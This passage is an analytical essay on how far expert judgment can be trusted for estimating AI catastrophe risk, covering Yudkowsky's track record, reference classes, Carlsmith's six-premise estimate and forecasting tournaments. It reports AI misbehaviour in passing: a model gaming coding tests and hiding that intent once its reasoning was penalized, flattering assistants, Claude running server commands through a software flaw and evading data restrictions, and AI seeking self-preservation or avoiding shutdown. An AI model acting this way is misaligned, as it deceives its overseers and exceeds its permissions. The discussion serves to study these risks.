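Another substitute is to check whether people reach the same conclusions independently. Yudkowsky comes close to proposing this test when he says that a real peer could have written *AGI Ruin* unprompted. He reports that apparently nobody did, and takes this as a sign that the ability is rare. But people would also fail to reproduce the list if it reflected one person's particular way of thinking, so the result can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

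The responses to the list don't settle the matter. One alignment researcher said that little in it was new and quickly named five important difficulties it had left out, so Yudkowsky was not the only person finding such problems. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, agreed with about half of the list and objected to most of the rest. One reader had written down their disagreements before seeing Christiano's and found that many were the same.

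That is better evidence than two people agreeing after a discussion, but it comes from only one reader, who chose to report a match. People in the same field also read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues, so they can make the same mistake without discussing the list with each other. A better test would recruit people with different training and have them write down their objections before seeing anyone else's.

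### Predictions with dates

Short-term predictions can show whether someone understands AI well before the larger question is settled. Four years after *AGI Ruin* appeared, the pseudonymous reviewer lc concluded in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's, though lc still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and early scientific advances to come from people working closely with AI tools. Yudkowsky had made fewer claims that anyone could check. According to lc, much of his argument relied on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and on intuitions he had not spelled out.

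Yudkowsky usually answers that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. That is possible, but lc points out that some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about how AI development will end had predicted its course fairly well. Commenters replied that the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano was smaller than the review implied, and that Christiano had also made mistakes. In 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

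That result favors Yudkowsky by about two to one, because he gave the outcome about twice as much probability. This is weak evidence, about as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after you see it land heads once. Showing that one person is the better judge would take many such results.

Judging someone's predictions fairly requires a record made before the outcomes are known, because memory is unreliable. Yudkowsky has said that events have supported his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated in 2008 whether AI would improve suddenly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions against the original text and found that people's recollections of the debate differed somewhat from what the two had argued. Admirers may also remember a person's successes better than their failures. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects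 some of Yudkowsky's failures because newcomers to the field often seemed unaware of them. Metaculus' *Eliezer Yudkowsky* provides part of such a record by listing his public predictions beside the site's community forecasts.

One of Yudkowsky's forecasts comes due at the end of 2026. In September 2022 he asked whether researchers would by then find a useful pattern inside a language model, with a meaning that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to one of lc's commenters, he bet the probability down to 25 percent. The question at least concerns how well people can understand AI systems, which bears more directly on the danger than a mathematics score does, but people may disagree about what counts as "unfamiliar".

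Researchers made several more dated forecasts in late 2026. Paul Christiano estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI more than a 50 percent chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement, while Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, gave it about 20 percent. Judged by the probability each gave to the actual outcome, the result will favor Kokotajlo by about 2.5 to 1 or more if this happens, and Erdil by about 1.6 to 1 or more if it doesn't.

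Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but they test knowledge of AI progress. The two also disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice, and someone who predicts AI progress correctly could still be wrong about both.

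If people have made no short-term predictions, we can check how well their method has worked for others. *Futurist predictions* does this for well-known futurists whose forecasts are old enough to score. It provides some information about a person who extends trends or reasons from technical detail. It is less useful for an ability like the one Yudkowsky describes, because we can't find other people who used the same method if nobody knows what it is.

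### Checking the warnings against later experiments

Some items in *AGI Ruin* describe problems that researchers can look for in today's models. Yudkowsky warned that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts will partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model sometimes cheated on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its written reasoning often revealed the plan. When the researchers penalized such reasoning during training, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

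This is a clear success for the warning, but it does little to distinguish Yudkowsky from his critics, because lc also accepts this item and notes that the heads of leading AI companies seem to understand it. A prediction is better evidence of who has better judgment when the other side expected something different.

Yudkowsky and Pope come closer to a real disagreement over another of Yudkowsky's warnings. Yudkowsky wrote that people who grade an AI's answers make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to please them will learn something other than what people want. Pope thought that training an AI to score well on some measure almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that measure, though his examples included models trained only to predict text.

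*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In data on people's choices between answers, an answer that matched the user's views was more likely to be chosen. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistake to a correct one.

The result supports Yudkowsky's warning about human graders. It doesn't refute Pope, because a model can pick up a habit of flattery without having the goal of pleasing its graders. It also doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion that a more powerful AI would kill people to score well. Yudkowsky had given his reasons for both warnings, so their success is stronger evidence for those reasons than for the ability he can't explain.

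## Why one-off, unprecedented questions are different

Advanced AI has never destroyed humanity and could do so only once, so someone with a strong intuition about the danger might say that studies of parolees and patients have no bearing on it. Clinicians made a similar objection to Meehl's work, arguing that each patient is unique. People were already disputing that argument before he published his book.

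### Whether group rates apply to one person

In 1942 the American psychologist Gordon Allport attacked the common inference that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In a passage that Recht quotes, Allport replied that this delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain to go straight. Anyone who knew all the causes in the case could say which, he argued, because psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial."

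Allport was describing what someone with complete knowledge could predict, and no parole board has it. The British epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a medical version of the objection in 1952. If every patient is unique, Hill wrote, then past patients can't guide a doctor any more than they can guide a statistician. But doctors prefer a treatment because of what they have seen happen before, perhaps in only two or three cases. Dawes and colleagues add that even experts who claim to judge purely by intuition defend their judgments by citing experience with similar people.

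Hill's reply also applies to AI risk. Anyone who dismisses base rates because AI is unprecedented can't then appeal to how new technologies usually turn out. Yudkowsky's argument about cynical veterans relies on the history of difficult projects, and many skeptics rely on the history of false alarms.

General knowledge can still apply to a unique event. Grove and Meehl point out that every explosion is unique, but each one follows the laws of chemistry.

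### Two revolvers

Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that odds don't matter if you act only once. In their example, a mad dictator makes you play Russian roulette and lets you choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. You will play only once, so there is no series of games to average over, but anyone who wants to live will choose the revolver with one round.

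The example shows that probabilities can guide a single decision, but it assumes you know how many rounds each revolver holds. Suppose nobody has opened either revolver, and two people who have handled them disagree about which is heavier. You still have to choose, but without known odds you have to decide whose impression to trust.

A question can be one-off without being unprecedented. A patient has a particular operation once, but surgeons may have performed it thousands of times, so the patient knows roughly how risky it is. An AI catastrophe would be both one-off and unprecedented, and most of the difficulty in estimating its risk comes from the lack of precedent.

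Even the odds of one in six depend on a simplified picture of the revolver, in which every chamber is equally likely to come up. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability comes from a method of prediction, which keeps some facts about a situation and ignores the rest. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds do, because it used facts that those odds ignore. The usual odds are still useful because long experience shows that they match what happens at the table, but nobody has that kind of experience with the odds of an AI catastrophe.

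### Why scoring by averages favors statistics

Recht uses a short derivation to explain why formulas do so well in Meehl's comparisons. Put everyone with the same recorded facts into one group. Let N be the total number of people, n the number in a group, and q the share of that group for whom the outcome happened. Everyone in the group gets the same prediction, p, because the recorded facts don't distinguish them. If S(p, 1) is the score when the outcome happens and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't, then

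average score = sum over groups of (n/N) × [q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)]

Each bracket contains only one group's prediction, so we can find the best p for each group separately. For a given scoring rule, the best p depends only on q, the group's outcome rate.

Suppose the score is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, so lower is better. (For a yes-or-no question, this is half the Brier score that forecasting tournaments use.) The best prediction for everyone in a group is q, the share of the group that has the outcome, and predicting p instead adds (p − q)² to the group's average score. If 40 of 100 parolees with the same recorded facts offend again, predicting 40 percent for all of them gives an average score of 0.24. An expert who says 70 percent for all of them scores 0.33. An expert who arbitrarily says 20 percent for half of them and 60 percent for the other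 half scores 0.28, even though the forecasts average 40 percent.

This is why Recht says that statistics wins almost by definition. Meehl's rules give the expert and the formula the same facts and score them by averages, so nothing can beat the group's true rate. An expert can match it only by making the same predictions.

The derivation doesn't prove that any particular formula will beat any particular expert, because nobody knows the true rates in advance. Statisticians estimate them from past cases, and there can be too few similar cases to do that. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts about parolees allow more than two million combinations, but he had data on about 3,000 men. He could estimate rates only by grouping men with the same total, regardless of which facts produced it. An expert could in principle have done better, so researchers still had to run the comparisons to find out whether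 experts did.

Recht calls the contest a "rigged game" because the choice of score determines which method is best. People affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average result, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score omits. The complaint is fair when a score leaves out something important, such as whether a sentence was just. It is weaker when everyone agrees on the goal, since a patient who wants to survive has good reason to choose the treatment with the best survival rate among similar patients.

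### What a formula needs

The derivation works only if there are few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, many cases to average over, and a future that resembles the past. Kahneman and Klein similarly say that building a formula requires an adequate list of cues, a reliably measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

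| Condition | Parole | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes | Yes | Yes, if forecasters define the event |
| Measurable criterion | Mostly, from arrests and parole violations | Only in part |
| Recorded and adequate cues | Partly | Records exist, but nobody knows which facts matter most |
| Many similar cases | Thousands | None |
| Future like the past | Roughly, for some years | In dispute |
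| Benefit worth the cost | Yes | Yes |

The outcome needs careful wording. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilization-scale catastrophe (C) from a permanent loss of humanity's future (E). Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, and it might also lose control of its future gradually, through institutional change, without any catastrophe. The total probability of permanent loss is therefore

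P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, thinks 30 percent of catastrophes would be permanent, and adds 2 percentage points for gradual loss. That person would answer 10 percent if asked about catastrophe and 5 percent if asked about permanent loss, so two people who give those two numbers might not disagree.

The outcome is also hard to measure. Extinction would be unmistakable, but nobody would be left to record it. If people survived but lost control of their future, no one could confirm on any particular date that the loss was permanent.

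Developers do record smaller failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. A statistician could count such incidents, but to estimate the chance of a larger failure from them, they would have to know how the frequency of failures falls as severity rises.

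Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids will hit Earth without having seen any do so. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that people have observed thousands of small impacts, from which scientists can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. Nobody has found a comparable relation between an AI system that misuses a website and one that takes over the world.

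The last uncertain condition is that the future will be like the past. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the newer ones. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is useful evidence about a slightly larger model but much weaker evidence about a system more capable than people. How much weaker is one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists.

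### Choosing a reference class

When there are no past cases of the same kind, a forecaster can look at cases that are similar in some respect, but the estimate then depends on which similarities the forecaster uses. This problem exists even when data are plentiful. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. They start with the death rate for white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises the estimate. His normal weight, five-mile daily walk and decision to stop smoking lower it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a correct rate for some group of men, and there are "as many probabilities as there are reference classes."

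The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed choosing the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl say this isn't quite satisfactory, because a rate becomes more stable gradually as cases are added, so there is no clear point at which a class has enough. The rule gives no answer for AI, because the narrowest relevant class, AI systems more capable than people, has no members. Broader classes have members, but people disagree about whether AI belongs in them.

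In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected several such classes and calculated rates for a 50-year period. The averages below give more weight to the cases Freitas-Groff considered more informative.

| Reference class | Rate | Weighted average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct as a result | 6.7% | 67% |
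| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The rates also measure different things, such as serious car defects and extinctions. Freitas-Groff describes the figure for current AI systems as tenuous, because it depends on assumptions about how likely an incident is to kill everyone.

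The figures for inventions show how much depends on drawing up the list. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple rate would be zero. Freitas-Groff instead used a standard statistical method that starts as if half an extinction and half a non-extinction had already occurred. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1)

A list of seven threatening inventions gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction, and a list of 81 gives about 0.6 percent. The choice of what to include can therefore change the answer tenfold, and it is a matter of judgment because nobody can say objectively which inventions would have looked threatening beforehand. The starting assumption also matters. Assuming one extinction and one non-extinction at the start would give 11 percent for the list of seven.

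Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate. For example, someone who relies on what humans did to other animals will get a higher estimate.

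Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these classes whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong if a class is only a starting point, since humans' effect on other species is some evidence about what greater intelligence can do. But they are right that the data don't determine which class to use. That choice depends on a theory of what makes AI dangerous or safe, so someone who thinks intelligence itself is dangerous will choose the species, and someone who thinks AI is an ordinary product will choose the products.

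### Prediction from theory

In his 1957 paper on when to overrule a formula, Meehl acknowledged that clinicians often have to rely on their own judgment because no formula exists. Grove and Meehl likewise write that "one cannot use something one does not have."

Meehl also recognized that a good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Physicists had no record of earlier bombs when they predicted that the first atomic bomb would explode. They relied on a rigorous theory of how a chain reaction spreads and exact measurements of the relevant properties of the material. Meehl thought psychologists seldom had either a theory or measurements of that quality.

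Arguments about AI risk fall well short of the first requirement. One of the best-known principles, instrumental convergence, is that a capable AI would seek resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. The principle is plausible and, as Freitas-Groff notes, has testable consequences, since other intelligent beings should behave the same way. But it doesn't specify what goals a given training method will produce or how strongly an AI will pursue them, whereas the physicists' theory gave them quantities they could calculate and test. Theories that predict safe AI have the same weakness, because nobody can derive from them how far today's training methods will keep working.

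Some theoretical warnings have proved correct on a small scale. For example, when OpenAI experimented with penalizing a model's visible plans to cheat, the result was what Yudkowsky's argument implied. A few such successes make a theory more credible, but physicists had tested their theory far more thoroughly before they relied on it for something new.

The second requirement is exact knowledge of the system. Developers have this in one sense, since they can copy every number inside an AI model, but they don't understand what those numbers will make the model do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but have now shifted toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also worries that models increasingly think without writing their reasoning down,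 which makes problems harder to catch. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's researchers announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Both teams study existing models, whereas a forecast about superintelligence concerns a system that nobody has built, as well as the companies and governments that will control it.

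A theory that meets neither requirement can still give reasons for worry or reassurance, but someone has to judge how far it applies and how much weight to give it against other considerations. No rule specifies how to do that, so the forecast depends on clinical judgment even when every step of the argument is written down.

### Probabilities that are not frequencies

On Meehl's view of probability, a probability of AI catastrophe can be meaningful even without a table of past cases or an adequate theory. He accepted that a probability can express how strongly the evidence supports a claim, without being the frequency of anything. A jury can reasonably think that a defendant is probably guilty without having a long series of identical crimes in which to count the guilty.

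Höltgen's account helps explain how anyone could check such a number. A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here d is the number of predictions, each p is a predicted probability, and each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ten forecasts of 30 percent are calibrated if three of the events happen. The events don't have to be similar, so one forecast can be about an election and another about a war. This is why Tetlock could score forecasts of one-off political events.

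But calibration over a mixed set of events is a poor guide when one event matters far more than the rest. Höltgen shows that people can anticipate how well their decisions will turn out overall if the predictions they use are calibrated within each set of events that matter equally. Nothing else on a forecaster's list matters as much as extinction. Suppose someone makes 1,000 forecasts, mostly about elections and prices, that add up to 300 expected events. Raising a single forecast about extinction from 5 to 50 percent would add only 0.45 to that total. The forecaster's calibration would look almost the same, even though the change could justify very different policies.

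Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and argue that without past rates or a sound theory, the forecaster is only guessing. They are right that a number carries no authority by itself, but governments still have to judge how likely the danger is, even if nobody states a number. Grove and Meehl point out that doing nothing is also a choice. A government that takes no precautions is assuming that the risk is low enough to accept, and that assumption needs as much support as a high estimate does.

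### How much one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5 percent chance by a certain date, another gives it 50 percent, and the date passes without one. The first forecaster had given this result a probability of 95 percent and the second had given it 50 percent, so the evidence favors the first by

0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 to 1

Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now give the first about a 66 percent chance, a small change after what might have been decades of argument.

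With ten independent questions of this kind, and nothing happening on any of them, the evidence would be much stronger:

1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613 to 1

This is why researchers can identify good forecasters of elections but not of AI catastrophe. But the ten questions have to be independent. If ten predicted disasters all depended on the same breakthrough in AI, and the breakthrough never came, the absence of all ten would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

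Splitting one question into shorter periods doesn't help either. If the forecasts cover ten years and each forecaster spreads the risk evenly, one year without a catastrophe favors the lower estimate by only about 1.07 to 1. All ten years together give 1.9 to 1 again.

If the catastrophe happened, the evidence would favor the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but if it killed everyone, nobody could use that evidence. So anyone alive to compare forecasts of extinction will see an outcome that favors the lower one, even if the higher one was closer to the truth.

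Very small probabilities are even harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the forecaster who always reports the true probability to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, and around a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with a good track record could still be greatly exaggerating rare dangers.

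The numbers are so large partly because, in the example, only about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and the forecasters don't answer the same questions. Suppose instead that both answer the same independent questions about rare events, and one always says 1 percent while the other always says one in a million. If none of the events happens, about 460 questions are enough to favor the lower forecasts by 100 to 1. So researchers could detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers, but they would have to use events such as floods or industrial accidents, and a forecaster who judges those well might still be wrong about AI.

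## Explicit estimates of AI risk compared with overall judgments

No tested formula exists for estimating AI risk, because there are no past cases from which to build one. But instead of relying on an overall impression, people can break the question into steps, put a probability on each step and multiply the probabilities. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then point to the step they think is wrong.

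### A chain of six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that, by 2070, people will permanently lose control of the world to AI systems they have built. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

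In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters for their own figures. They answered separately at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform and gave final forecasts in May. Nate Soares of MIRI supplied a third set, chosen quickly and without much deliberation, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, if all the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Soares |
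|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% | 95% |
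| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Breaking up the question shows where these people disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, with figures that multiply to 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. For the last three premises, their figures multiply to 0.5 percent and his to 25 percent. The largest gap is over whether people could contain AI systems that had already done enormous damage. The last premise is partly an ethical question, about how bad it would be for humans to lose power, but that explains little of the difference. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent for that premise, their product would still have been only 0.5 percent.

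The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises were true. Their median answer was 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This doesn't prove that any of them contradicted themselves, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90 and 20 percent, another gives them 20 and 90, and a third gives 20 and 20. The median for each step is 20 percent, so the product of the medians is 4 percent. But the forecasters' own products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

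Carlsmith did not move far toward the superforecasters' view, because he had found little in their written arguments to change his mind and their record on such long-term questions was unproven. He also suspected that the disagreement was mostly about how much weight to give each consideration. Such weights are hard to argue about, but good forecasters might be better at judging them. That is a claim to the kind of tacit judgment Meehl tested, in which people can name the cues they use but not the weights. By writing out six premises, Carlsmith had moved this judgment from the conclusion to the individual premises.

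### Why the chain is not an actuarial formula

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities is mechanical, but each probability is itself a clinical judgment. Nobody fitted them to outcomes or tested the method on other catastrophes. The long record of formulas predicting better than experts therefore doesn't show that his 5 percent estimate is more accurate than someone's overall impression.

Even the improper formulas that Dawes defended had an advantage here. He used them to rank applicants or patients, and an interviewer who rates everybody's motivation too low by the same amount will still put them in the right order. Carlsmith's chain has to give the right level for a single case. If every figure is somewhat too low, the errors multiply:

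0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Few people can tell whether to assign 80 or 90 percent to a belief about the next half-century, but using 90 instead of 80 at every step in the chain doubles the final estimate.

Carlsmith reported that when he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He also reported that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Goldberg found the same inconsistency in the psychologists he studied, and Carlsmith's explicit method did not remove it. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he had reconsidered, or whether his overall impression had changed first.

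Other people's agreement with the 5 percent estimate is weaker support than it looks. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his figures for the premises gave 3 percent before he looked at Carlsmith's, and that he would now say about 4. But Shah used the same six premises, and anyone moderately unsure about each of six premises will get a low number.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

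That last point is the main objection to the method. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which made the nomination about 2 percent likely. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

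Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate a outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages make several mistakes. They may treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the outcome. They avoid probabilities close to 100 percent because these sound overconfident, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Most importantly, they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. If Trump had won four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and therefore more likely to win the fifth.

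A simple example shows how large this last mistake can be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance. If AI is easy to control, each step has a 10 percent chance. Seen separately, every step is 50 percent likely, and multiplying six of them gives

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

But the six steps share a cause, and the true probability of all six is

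0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%

Someone who updated properly would reach the same answer by multiplying. After two or three steps had come true, they would be nearly sure that AI was hard to control, so they would give each later step a probability of about 90 percent. The multiplication is valid, but it requires people to imagine several surprises in a row and change their minds after each one.

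Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. If people give every step about 50 percent to seem reasonable, n steps give a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and under 2 percent for six, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares's own answers also depended on the number of steps. He got 77 percent from a version with three steps and 69 percent from the version with six, and thought both were too low. Carlsmith got about 5 percent from either version, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent.

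Soares added that moderate uncertainty about each condition can also make catastrophe look likely, if a person lists the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent will conclude that survival has a 22.5 percent chance.

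Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. A single overall probability is likely to be too high when a prediction does require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any shared cause a separate premise. He had some sympathy with Soares's point that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further. He had already been considering revising his estimate for the fifth premise to link it more closely to the fourth.

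Yudkowsky picked Silver's forecast because it had failed, so it doesn't prove the general objection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project said that the best forecasters there routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises got a lower number by multiplying than by answering directly, as Yudkowsky would expect. But their direct answer was still only 1 percent, while Soares's was more than 77 percent. How people combine the steps therefore explains little of the disagreement between Soares and the superforecasters.

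### Judging in parts and judging whole

Experiments give some support to estimating a quantity in parts. In 1975 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues gave 151 people estimation problems, some whole and some divided into parts. People were more accurate on the divided problems, especially when they knew little about the subject. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Armstrong reported further experiments with 280 people. Dividing the problem helped when the quantity was very large and uncertain, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

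These results don't carry over easily to a chain of probabilities. When someone estimates a quantity by multiplying, one factor may be too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel. But if people avoid giving probabilities near 100 percent in a chain, their errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel.

Studies of expert judgment give stronger support for breaking a judgment into parts, but mostly where researchers knew the outcomes. The pathologists' separate ratings of Hodgkin's slides predicted survival only because Einhorn had weighted them using the patients' survival times. The checklists used to assess sexual offenders are closer to what Carlsmith did, and judgments made with them were more accurate on average than unaided ones. But researchers chose the risk factors on those lists by studying which offenders reoffended, and nobody can choose the premises of an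 argument about AI catastrophe that way.

The better reason to break up the question is that other people can then examine each part. Carlsmith said he mainly hoped to make disagreement more productive, and his premises did that by showing that the superforecasters' doubts were mostly about the later steps.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mainly concerned the chance of disaster by 2100, though its short-term questions have already provided some evidence about forecasters' accuracy. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of either experts or superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing the arguments of other teams. The organizers offered money for persuasive arguments. They couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so on long-term questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other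 participants would say.

A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a later summary by the institute.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
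| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are those who specialized in AI. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

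Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of soon being proved wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were. That evidence concerns only one side, though superforecasters didn't have to fear early correction of their forecasts for 2100 either.

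The format may also have been at fault. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that the work took much longer than they expected, that others' notes were often hasty, and that written comments were a poor way to explore such a complicated disagreement.

The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Their accuracy shows that they understood the other participants, but it is weak evidence that they understood the risks, because a large group can share a mistake, and anyone who shares it will find the group easy to predict.

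### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another, smaller study, this time only on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were experts on AI and related subjects, and their median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and their median was 0.12 percent. A journal later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

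The two groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. Again, neither side moved much toward the other.

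The disagreement seemed to come mainly from different expectations about what would happen after 2030 and different ways of reasoning in general, rather than from misunderstood arguments or different expectations about the next few years. Skeptics relied more on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes an extreme outcome within decades look unlikely. Concerned participants gave more weight to how a more capable AI would differ from earlier technologies. Events before 2030 were unlikely to settle which approach was better, because both are compatible with most of what could happen by then.

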